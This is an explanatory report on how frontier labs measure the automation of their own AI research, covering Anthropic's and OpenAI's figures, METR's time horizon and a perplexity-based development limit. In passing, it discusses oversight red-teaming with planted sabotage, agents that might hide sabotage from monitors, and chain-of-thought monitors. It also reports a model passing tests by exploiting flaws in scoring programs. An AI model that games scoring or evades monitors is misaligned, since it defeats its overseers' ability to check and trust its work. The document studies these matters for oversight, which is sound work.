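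A rise in recorded incidents may mean that agents are misbehaving more or that the lab is watching them more closely, and a lab that doesn't monitor its agents could truthfully report no known incidents. Oversight red-teaming, the third metric in the table, could help estimate how many incidents go undetected. Suppose a lab plants 100 acts of sabotage and its monitors catch 60 of them. If they also catch 12 real attempts, the true number is probably around 20. This assumes that real sabotage is as easy to catch as planted sabotage, but it may well be harder, since an agent acting on its own might have more reason to hide than one following a researcher's orders.

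### Spending and permissions

Capital share is the percentage of a lab's research spending that goes to computing. As agents take over work from people, more of the money should go to computing and less to salaries. Capital share is among the easiest of the fourteen metrics to collect, because labs already keep accounts of their spending and tax rules define research spending in a fairly standard way.

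The capital share is also easy to misread. A hypothetical lab that spends $600 million a year on computing for research and $400 million on salaries and everything else has a capital share of 60%. If it spends an additional $1 billion on computing the next year to train a larger model, the share rises to 80%, even though agents do no more of the work than before. Cheaper chips could lower the share. If the original computing had cost $300 million, the share would have been 43%, regardless of how much of the work agents did.

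Chan and colleagues suggest interpreting capital share alongside how a lab divides its computing among different uses. In the invented lab, all the extra computing went to training and none to internal inference, the computing a lab's own agents use as they work. A rise in internal inference would be better evidence of automation, especially if it grew faster than the computing used to serve customers, since a company that is simply growing would tend to use more of both.

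The debate about METR's visit to Anthropic shows why the distinction matters. METR attributed about 80% of the company's acceleration to greater use of AI in research, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports that some sceptics instead credited spending on computing, which was growing even faster than the models' abilities. METR had ruled out training compute as the cause, but training is only one use of computing. With a published breakdown of the other uses, outsiders could have examined the sceptics' explanation more closely.

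Permission lists record which actions agents may take and who must approve each one. Typical entries would be changing a live product's code, starting a training run, releasing a model or opening sensitive data. A lab has to make these decisions anyway when it gives agents access, so most of the work is collecting them from different teams and keeping the list up to date. Of the fourteen metrics, this one is closest to OpenAI's idea of review triggers, because each entry links an action to a required level of human approval.

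Such lists also help with security. Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents have insider-level access to a lab's most sensitive code, data and models, and that someone who compromised an agent could subtly influence the development of future systems. A lab that doesn't know what its agents are allowed to do can't easily judge how much damage a compromised one could cause.

A list of rules can differ a lot from what people do. Managers may grant exceptions freely, and someone who approves agents' requests all day may stop reading them. An entry such as "may edit code" could cover both correcting a typo and rewriting the software that trains the next model, but very specific entries would be hard to compare between labs with different systems. An agent that makes fewer mistakes than a person might also need less supervision for the same action, so broad permissions are not always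 more dangerous.

### What to count

None of the fourteen metrics is ready to serve as a common measure. Chan and colleagues warn that labs could define tasks or credit AI's contribution differently, which would make comparisons of their figures misleading. A common measure would need a defined unit of work, a stated denominator and a rule for what counts as human involvement. It would also have to resist gaming and let outsiders verify it without exposing a lab's secrets.

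Before counting anything, labs would have to agree on which activities to count. RAND's October 2026 review offers a taxonomy of RSI-relevant activity for this purpose. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) includes systems that revise their own outputs, train on data they generate or conduct AI research. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a preprint from China that grades systems from Level 1, where people largely lead development, to Level 5. At the higher levels, systems can improve the way they improve themselves. Classifications like these could stop a lab from counting an agent that corrects its own draft together with one that trains a new model, but they don't settle how to measure the amount of activity within a category.

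Sarma and colleagues found a lack of systematic reporting, from frontier labs to leading hardware vendors. Chan and colleagues' fourteen metrics would fill only part of that gap. Several relate to the share of research that is automated. The metric for the distribution of computing would show how much computing power goes to experiments, but labs would have to add a category to show how much goes to experiments that AI directs. None of the fourteen could be used to trace a finished improvement in a model back to an idea that came from AI. The survey of high-stakes decisions comes closest, because it covers whether AI proposed the options.

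The task is the obvious unit of work. Epoch AI suggests tracking what fraction of the tasks on its list AI has automated. That fraction would be simple to compare, but if every task had equal weight, automating a trivial task would raise it as much as automating the choice of research direction. Lines of code are a worse unit because, as Anthropic warned about its own figures, code volume probably overstates the real gain in productivity.

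The choice of denominator, the total used to calculate agents' share of the work, matters even more. Suppose that in one month a lab's agents finish 900 tasks of 10 minutes each, and its people finish 100 tasks of 20 hours each. Automation is 90% by task count, because agents completed 900 of the 1,000 tasks, but only about 7% by hours, because they worked 150 of the 2,150 hours.

Both figures are correct. The lab could calculate a third by estimating how long a person would have needed for the agents' work. At three hours per task, the agents did the equivalent of 2,700 hours of human work, and automation is 57%. This is probably closest to what most people mean by automation, but the three hours is a guess. The figure also includes cheap experiments that the lab would never have paid a person to run. A sensible standard would require labs to report automation by both task count and hours,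 since a large gap between the two shows that agents are doing many short tasks while people do the long ones.

Even then, the labs would need a rule for which tasks count as "finished" by an agent. According to the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic considers that its model Claude "leads" a piece of work if it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt under human supervision. A lab that counted only unsupervised work would report much less automation for the same practices. Instead of using the word "lead", labs could report whether a person chose the task, whether anyone examined the result before the lab used it, and how often that examination changed anything. If a reviewer has approved a thousand results without changing one, the agents may be excellent or the reviewer may have stopped checking, and the retrospectives could help to determine which.

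A well-defined percentage could still be a poor guide to the pace of research. Chan and colleagues note that agents might do nearly everything at a lab while one human task, such as setting the research direction, continued to limit its speed. Automating that task could make progress much faster but barely change the percentage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that the fourteen metrics come with no clear value at which automation becomes excessive. This objection is hard to answer because a reading of 95% might be harmless at one lab and come just before a sudden acceleration at another.

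### Gaming, verification and secrecy

Chan and colleagues worry that companies will understate automation for fear of government intervention, while a company about to sell shares might prefer to overstate it. Either could do so without lying, by changing what it counts as one task. If the lab in the invented example recorded its agents' 900 tasks as 30 batches of 30, agents would have completed 30 of 130 tasks, and automation by count would fall from 90% to 23%.

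A fixed definition of a task would prevent that trick. Using several metrics together would make other tricks harder, since a lab that relabelled agents' work to lower its count would still have to explain why its agents were using more computing power. Figures from records that a lab keeps for other purposes, such as its accounts, are also harder to adjust than survey answers.

Because the labs would collect most of the data themselves, Chan and colleagues want independent organisations to corroborate it or gather some of it under standard protocols. METR's assessment of Anthropic is an early and not entirely reassuring trial of this approach. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned the report, that METR has close ties to the industry, and that METR gave its 80% estimate "with substantial uncertainty". Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers can't retrace how METR reached the figure.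 Financial auditors work under similar restrictions and seldom publish a client's ledgers, but people trust their opinions largely because they check the ledgers against publicly known accounting rules. Automated research has no such rules yet, and a common measure could supply some of them.

Some figures may be too sensitive to publish, so Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting. They name AI use in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the distribution of computing and capital share as promising candidates. Reports on AI use in high-stakes decisions would expose a lab's strategy and how it makes decisions. Reports of subversion could reveal specific vulnerabilities and damage confidence in the company's products. Figures on computing would show rivals how much a lab has and how productively the lab uses it. In 2024, many labs stopped disclosing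 how much computing their main training runs used.

Capital share has the weakest case for secrecy because it shows only the broad structure of a lab's spending. A government could publish the number and severity of subversion incidents, even if this embarrassed the lab, and withhold only the methods, which could help attackers.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, instead recommends that labs share information about trends and risks in automation with the public, and that Congress legislate for transparency. A guest post on the same proposals, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, accepts that some particularly sensitive information may be suitable only for the US government, but argues that publishing the rest would help outside scientists do better work on alignment and security. Confidential reports would do little for those scientists, and the reports'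 value would depend on whether the government had people able to interpret them. IFP wants a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI.

Chan and colleagues suggest reporting industry-wide aggregates as one way to limit what a report reveals. With only a handful of frontier labs, this offers limited protection. If two labs contribute to a published total, each can subtract its own figure to learn the other's. Averages can also hide the lab that a regulator most needs to know about. If automation is at 10% in four labs and 90% in a fifth, the average is 26%, and a government could not tell from that figure which lab to visit.

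## What Anthropic and OpenAI report about their own automation

OpenAI published figures on the automation of its research on 6 September 2026, and Anthropic published its own on 17 September, before anyone had agreed on a common measure. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that OpenAI thinks labs should have to publish such figures, and that Anthropic thinks other labs could reproduce its method. The two companies used different units, so their figures can't show which has automated more.

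### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

The index is one of three measurements that Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The other two measure how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. For the index, Anthropic graded its own research on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 to AL5.

At AL0, AI plays no part in the work. AL1 and AL2 cover AI assistance short of collaboration. At AL3, AI "collaborates", meaning it can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task while a person supervises. At AL5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI system would identify a problem, determine the work required, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement.

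Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the automation level.

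IT之家 doesn't say how the categories are weighted, which affects what the 26% means. If the 378 detailed categories counted equally, Claude would lead about 98 of them, trivial or not. If Anthropic weighted them by staff time, work that agents had already taken over would count for little, because people would no longer spend much time on it.

The jump from under 1% to 26% may also overstate how much changed in six months, because a task counts only once it reaches AL4. Suppose AI does 45% of the work in each of 100 categories, and a better model raises that to 55%. If "most of a task" means more than half, the share of categories that AI leads goes from zero to 100%. Publishing the share of work at every level each time would make such jumps easier to recognise.

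For the same reason, the index is an unreliable basis for forecasts. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes this projection as agreeing with other methods. But moving from AL4 to AL5 means removing the human supervisor. Anthropic could decline to do that no matter how capable Claude became, so a fast rise in AL4 work is weak evidence of when AL5 will arrive.

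Using Claude as the rater is another weakness. Claude may rate work done by Claude models too highly, and if one copy gathers the evidence and another grades it, both could miss the same things. Written records also omit some human contributions, such as a remark in a corridor that persuades a colleague to drop a bad experiment. Anthropic could estimate the error by having outsiders rate a few hundred of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. It plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to its internal data, and they would be well placed to do this.

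Chan and colleagues worry that agents will help capabilities research more than safety research. Anthropic's computing figures are mildly reassuring on this point, though they cover only one week. From 13 to 20 July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research, but about 12% of the computing power for research driven by AI. Anthropic cautions that safety research often needs less computing power than training does, so safety's share of computing power is a poor guide to the total effort.

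### OpenAI's two reports

In September OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks lasting up to several days under human direction (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, 2026). Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that, unlike the intern, could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026). OpenAI's definition of an intern includes no success rate, so a system could qualify whether it finished one such task in ten or nine in ten.

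OpenAI measured agents' work in agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of an agent's running time. By mid-August the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one in June. The figure measures time, although Kahn describes it as days of "research output". An agent that spends eight hours failing to fix a bug adds as much to it as one that spends eight hours making a discovery. The total is also a poor guide to the typical researcher's use of agents, because use varied widely. At OpenAI's public prices, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agents a day, while those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth.

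More than half of the successful tasks in the longer, four-to-eight-hour range still needed at least one human intervention. Kahn takes these hours as the time the agents spent, while Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* takes them as the estimated time a person would need. The difference could be large, since an agent may finish in twenty minutes what would take a programmer a day.

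OpenAI's second edition, in November, grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need to do them. Between March and October, the share that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI called the results "jagged" because they varied so much by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories, including 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

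The two editions are hard to compare because they use different measures. The September report gave the share of successful tasks that needed help, whereas the November report gave the share of all tasks that succeeded without it. If both figures applied to the same 100 tasks of four to eight hours, agents would have finished 35 alone. Those 35 would be fewer than half of the successes, so more than 70 tasks would have succeeded in total. The 35% figure alone could therefore give the false impression that the other 65 tasks failed.

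The agent-workday figures are similarly hard to compare. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian summary of the November report, gives a rise from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. The September figure was per eight hours of human labour. If researchers worked ten-hour days, 5.7 per day would equal about 4.6 per eight hours.

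### Why the figures don't compare

Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% are not directly comparable, because the companies differ in what they count, what they divide it by, how much human help they allow and who does the rating.

| | Anthropic's index | OpenAI's agent-workdays | OpenAI's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Research work that AI leads | Eight-hour blocks of agents' running time | Tasks that agents finish alone |
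| Divided by | All the research work measured | Human workdays, or researchers per day | Tasks of a given length that researchers gave to agents |
| Human help allowed | Supervision | Any amount | None |
| Who or what rates the work | Claude | No rater, since usage records suffice | An AI classifier |

The three measures can give very different results for the same lab. In an invented example, a lab has ten researchers, and its work falls into four equal categories: choosing experiments, writing code, monitoring training runs and analysing results. Ten agents run day and night but do only the monitoring, and they handle 79% of those tasks without help.

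The lab is 25% automated on a scheme like Anthropic's, because AI leads one of the four categories. The agents run for 240 hours a day, which is 30 agent-workdays, or 3.0 for each of the ten researchers. The success rate is 79%, because the researchers give agents only monitoring tasks. If the lab then manages to do the same monitoring with five agents, its agent-workdays fall by half and the other two figures do not change. If the researchers start giving agents coding tasks that the agents usually fail, the success rate drops even though agents are doing more of the lab's research.

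The word "leads" also makes the two companies' reports harder to compare. If a researcher gives an agent a day's work, spots a mistake halfway through and tells the agent to correct it, Anthropic could count that as work Claude led, because Claude did most of it under supervision. OpenAI would not count it among the tasks that agents completed on their own.

The raters add an error of unknown size. OpenAI uses a classifier to rate whether an agent succeeded, while Anthropic uses Claude to rate how much of the work AI did, and nobody has published a test of either rater on the other company's records. An outside evaluator with access to both labs could apply both methods to a sample of each lab's records. This would be an inexpensive first step towards a common measure, and both companies could keep their own.

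Comparable figures from other developers would help. Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Google has also released data on how AI performs in its internal work, and he treats the data as consistent with OpenAI's. Musk has admitted that Grok's development is not yet fully automated, which places xAI below AL5 but doesn't show how far below.

### METR's time horizon

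An outside test avoids some of these problems because every model attempts the same tasks. The best known is METR's time horizon. METR hires skilled programmers to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

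One task, which takes people about eight hours, is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips. On this measure, OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds and GPT-5 had one of about three hours, which the newsletter Understanding AI calculates is 5,400 times as long. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and the model may finish a three-hour task in minutes.

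Evaluators can disagree about scoring even when the set of tasks is fixed. In June 2026, METR gave three values for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours. The only difference was how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated.

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten tasks of equal length. It solves three honestly, passes four by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if cheating counts as success, and 50% (three of six) if the evaluator discards the four dishonest attempts. The horizon is therefore shorter than the tasks' length under the first rule, longer under the second, and equal to it under the third.

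The strict rule suits someone who wants to know how much useful work the model can do, while the lenient rule may be better for someone worried about what it could accomplish by any means. A standard could require evaluators to report results under both rules and the number of attempts that involved cheating.

The two larger values are also unreliable because METR has few tasks that long. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, could work for "at least" 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. A value of 270 hours comes from extending the curve far beyond that limit, where a small change in the success rate greatly changes the estimate.

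Naam raises a different objection, that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks a machine can score and that agents do much worse in messy real work. OpenAI's figures support him on the size of the gap. In October, its agents completed fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, although GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours in June under even the strictest scoring.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening. He calculates the length of task at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time, and finds that it grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's curve predict. This argument is less convincing, because OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved. If researchers give a better agent harder problems, its success rate can stay flat while its ability rises. METR's tasks don't change like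 this, which is an advantage for tracking progress over time.

### Whether automation speeds up research

None of the figures so far measures acceleration, meaning an increase in how fast models improve. That pace depends partly on how valuable the agents' work is.

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, July 2026). The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. Two cases can't support a general estimate, and newer models may do better, but these results show that an agent can do all the engineering for a project without producing research that experts accept.

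In OpenAI's November report, researchers said that people had supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those working on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all of them. Some specialists in pretraining, the first and largest stage, said they had developed solutions jointly with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one said that Codex had suggested important ideas. These accounts are recollections, and researchers may prefer to remember an idea as their own.

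OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Taken literally, the first answer means that six people with agents are worth at least ten without them, or about 1.7 times as much per person. But the programmers' misjudgement in METR's 2025 trial is a reason not to take it literally. METR (2026) similarly criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

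Even an accurate figure for researchers' productivity would not give the pace of progress, because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments to run. Estimates of how much this matters differ. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress through staff productivity would take a boost roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a fortyfold speed-up of researchers' work and finds it implausibly high. It guesses that a speed-up of about five times would be enough to double progress, and it puts the figure implied by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, at around eight.

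In a simple model, if researchers work *s* times faster with the same computing power, progress speeds up by a factor of *s* raised to a power *a*, where *a* is less than 1. If researchers must work five times faster to double progress, *a* is about 0.43. If they must work eight times faster, it is about 0.33, and if they must work 40 times faster, about 0.19. A lab whose researchers really did work four times faster would then progress 1.8, 1.6 or 1.3 times as fast, so the same survey result could be consistent with a near-doubling of progress or a fairly modest gain.

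The alternative is to measure the pace of progress directly and then ask what caused it. In September, Anthropic reported that it had not seen a sustained doubling of that pace, which is also a threshold in its safety rules. Two months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

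Part of the increase came from adding data on recent models that Anthropic had used only internally. Mowshowitz notes that this raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. If a lab doesn't release its strongest models, outsiders who track public releases will see an acceleration late or not at all.

METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that the gain came mainly from AI helping people, with fully autonomous work contributing less. A standard that applied only to work at AL5 would have missed all of this acceleration. In May, METR had already criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation.

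METR's conclusion about causes is less certain than its measurement of the pace. The timing is consistent with that conclusion, and METR had about 15 staff interviews and a large amount of internal data. But METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. The estimate also covers progress on well-specified tasks, where agents help most and improvement is easiest to score.

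OpenAI reached nearly the opposite conclusion about its own pretraining. Its pretraining results improved much faster in 2026 than before, which OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only "in a smaller part to automation". It also says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. Both accounts could be correct, since pretraining depends heavily on long, expensive experiments, whereas METR's estimate reflects everything that raises a model's scores.

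OpenAI reports that its models' overall capability has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, measured on its internal version of Epoch AI's index. That rate is about 17% higher than Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year for the frontier since late 2024. METR, by contrast, found a 90% increase at Anthropic with a similar index. But Anthropic's figure compares the company with its own past, while OpenAI's compares its recent progress with an industry-wide trend that began later and had already steepened. The two figures can't show whether AI is speeding up one company's research more than the other's, because they don't share a starting date or a set of models.

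## A shared limit based on perplexity

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki proposed a common measure that does not depend on the share of a lab's research that agents do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post for OpenAI, he published the company's internal record of how well its models predict text and encouraged other developers to be equally open. Developers would then agree on a score that none of them would pass until people could monitor AI behaviour better. Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders built on the idea in a post calling for limits on how far AI may surpass people.

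### How to calculate perplexity

A language model treats text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives a probability to every token that could come next. To test a model, a developer runs it on "held-out" text, which it did not see in training, and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average of minus the logarithm of those probabilities, and perplexity is the exponential of that average. For *n* tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

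log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125. The negative base-2 logarithms are 1, 2, 1 and 3, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.75 bits. With natural logarithms, the average is 1.21 nats. The perplexity is 3.36 either way, because 2 to the power 1.75 equals *e* to the power 1.21. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on machine learning, notes that the base makes no difference as long as the logarithm and the exponential use the same one.

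A perplexity of 3.36 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.36 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0, so lower is better.

Pretraining adjusts a model to lower this same quantity, which engineers call the cross-entropy loss, so a developer can watch it fall during training and stop when it nears a limit. Most tests of ability come later. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, developers often learn what a model can do only after they have built it.

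### OpenAI's figures

The main text of Pachocki's post gives the figures without a unit. It equates perplexity with cross-entropy loss, which developers usually calculate in nats, so the figures are probably in nats. The table converts them both ways.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity if in nats | Perplexity if in bits | Ability that OpenAI links to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | 1.99 | Fluent conversation |
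| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | 1.88 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model, not named | About 0.76 | 2.14 | 1.69 | Resolving open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 1.60 to 1.62 | Further "transformative" abilities, not yet known |

A standard would have to specify the unit, since a limit of 0.70 bits is 0.49 nats, which is far stricter than a limit of 0.70 nats.

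Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test data as a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki chose this dataset because OpenAI relies on it most, but concedes that it is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. The scores would be different on novels or news articles.

Pachocki defends the measure by arguing that new abilities have tended to appear as it fell. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when it upgraded to the model at 0.76, which began solving them one after another. He thinks the same could happen in research on pretraining "as soon as 2027", and that work on monitoring would probably not keep up.

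He also says it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these scores. Eliezer Yudkowsky put it more bluntly in a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which ability would appear at which score. Mowshowitz adds that the lower score may not have caused the jump in mathematics, because the models were improving in many ways at once. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore a forecast, based on a handful of past cases, that something important will happen there. It gives a committee some reason to be careful around 0.70, but little reason to prefer 0.70 to 0.72.

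### The proposed limits

Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in that range by the time anyone first uses them. He also wants them to agree on how to attack each other's safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. He proposes a first limit on development, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and a concrete milestone that developers must reach before passing that limit. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the tools that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits would follow in the same form.

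PYMNTS reports that he set neither a value nor a date for the first limit. The milestone needs at least as much work, because it requires only "a successor to chain-of-thought monitors", and a lab could build one that works badly. A testable version would require a specific result, such as catching 95 of 100 planted acts of sabotage by a model that has information about the monitor. Developers would also need to agree on who runs that test.

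On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, extended the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. OpenAI now proposed two principles: there should be evolving limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, they would have to show that they can still monitor the model. The post calls perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" and recommends using it with other evaluations.

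The principle of limits relative to people goes further than Pachocki did. His limit would lapse once monitoring was good enough, but Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI, one whose goals exactly match people's, could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They would raise the limits as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. Perplexity is badly suited to this because it doesn't compare the model with people. A score of 0.70 on OpenAI's code does not show whether the model is slightly or vastly better than a good engineer at any part of an engineer's work.

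Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). He expects monitoring and alignment to limit progress at first, but thinks society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should be. OpenAI has no mechanism for that decision. The company had already written in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that people around the world should democratically set the bounds for the most powerful systems, and that it did not yet know how to arrange this.

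### Weaknesses and possible repairs

Pachocki concedes that developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, which makes their scores hard to compare. A limit would also give labs a reason to score badly. A lab could stay within a limit measured on code by training its model on less code of that kind. The model would score worse on the test but might be just as capable at biology or persuasion.

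A third party, such as a safety institute, could fix much of this by holding a shared dataset that nobody may train on. The dataset should mix code, scientific papers and ordinary prose, so that a lab could not avoid reaching the limit by neglecting one of them. It should also be recent, because older text may already be in the training data. The third party would have to replace the text periodically and run some older models on each new version, so that scores from different years remained comparable.

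Labs also split text into tokens differently, a problem missing from Pachocki's list of weaknesses. The Gradient's *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling* gives the extreme case of a model that predicts single characters, which can have a much lower perplexity than one that predicts whole words without being the better model. Suppose two models read the same 3,000-byte file. One splits it into 1,000 tokens and averages 0.90 nats per token, while the other splits it into 900 longer tokens and averages 1.00. Both total 900 nats, so they predict the file equally well, yet their scores differ by more than those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

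Dividing by bytes fixes this, because the number of bytes in a text is the same for every model. Both models in the example come to 0.43 bits per byte. OpenAI's own chart may need this correction, because the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published scores may not account for the change. If the newer models use longer tokens, their scores understate how much they improved.

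The most serious weakness, which Pachocki also concedes, is that perplexity doesn't reflect gains made after pretraining. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which makes it far more capable but leaves its perplexity unchanged. On Epoch AI's index, models that don't reason improve by 6 points a year, while the frontier has improved by 14 a year since reasoning models appeared. Mowshowitz finds little difference on OpenAI's chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Under a limit set in 2023 slightly beyond GPT-4's score, OpenAI could therefore have built every reasoning model up to GPT-5.2.

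No adjustment to perplexity can fix this. A standard would need a second limit, based on tests of the finished model with its tools and plenty of time to reason. A developer would have to stop at whichever limit it reached first. Both OpenAI posts allow for other measurements but don't name them. The choice of measurements matters a great deal, because the standard would have to rely mostly on them whenever progress came from reasoning.

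A better score does not always mean more accurate answers, either. PYMNTS cites Google DeepMind researchers on this point, and *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, a 2026 conference paper, proves it mathematically. The paper shows that if a compact model of the usual design predicts at least one sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another on which it has very low perplexity but is wrong.

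A simpler case shows how perplexity can favour the less accurate of two models. Suppose a test has ten tokens, with only two possibilities for each. The first model gives the correct token a probability of 0.6 nine times and 0.4 once, so the token it rates more likely is correct nine times, and its log-perplexity is 0.55 nats. The second gives the correct token 0.9 eight times and 0.4 twice, so it is right only eight times, but its log-perplexity is lower, and so better, at 0.27 nats. This would be a strong objection to using perplexity to choose a model for a hospital, but it matters less for a limit on development, where the aim is to measure roughly how powerful a model is.

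Pachocki also acknowledges that log-perplexity has an unknown floor. It can't reach zero because some of any text is unpredictable even in principle, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error, but if it were 0.30, the same fall would remove only a fifth. Near the floor, smaller falls would correspond to larger gains in ability, so limits set at equal intervals could allow increasingly large jumps. Researchers can estimate the floor by training models of several sizes and extrapolating the curve, but the estimate is uncertain and depends on the dataset. It would be safer to set each new limit only after studying the models that reached the last one.

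Pachocki's list omits outside verification, which a limit would depend on. OpenAI calculated its own scores on data the public can't see. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data, and that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but can't rule it out. An outside tester with a larger dataset could settle the question.

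The tester would need probabilities from the pretrained model, which labs are reluctant to hand over, but it could run the test on the lab's secure computers and take away only the total. It would also need to confirm that the lab had supplied its strongest model rather than a copy saved halfway through training. Training logs would help, since they record the loss throughout a run.

### Reactions from developers and researchers

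When Pachocki's post appeared, no other developer had publicly agreed to the proposal, as far as The Vanguard USA (2026) could tell from the post and TechCrunch's report on it. Microsoft soon supported part of it. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, announced that its MAI-2 Base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are directly comparable because Microsoft splits text into tokens the same way OpenAI does and had OpenAI's permission to use the data.

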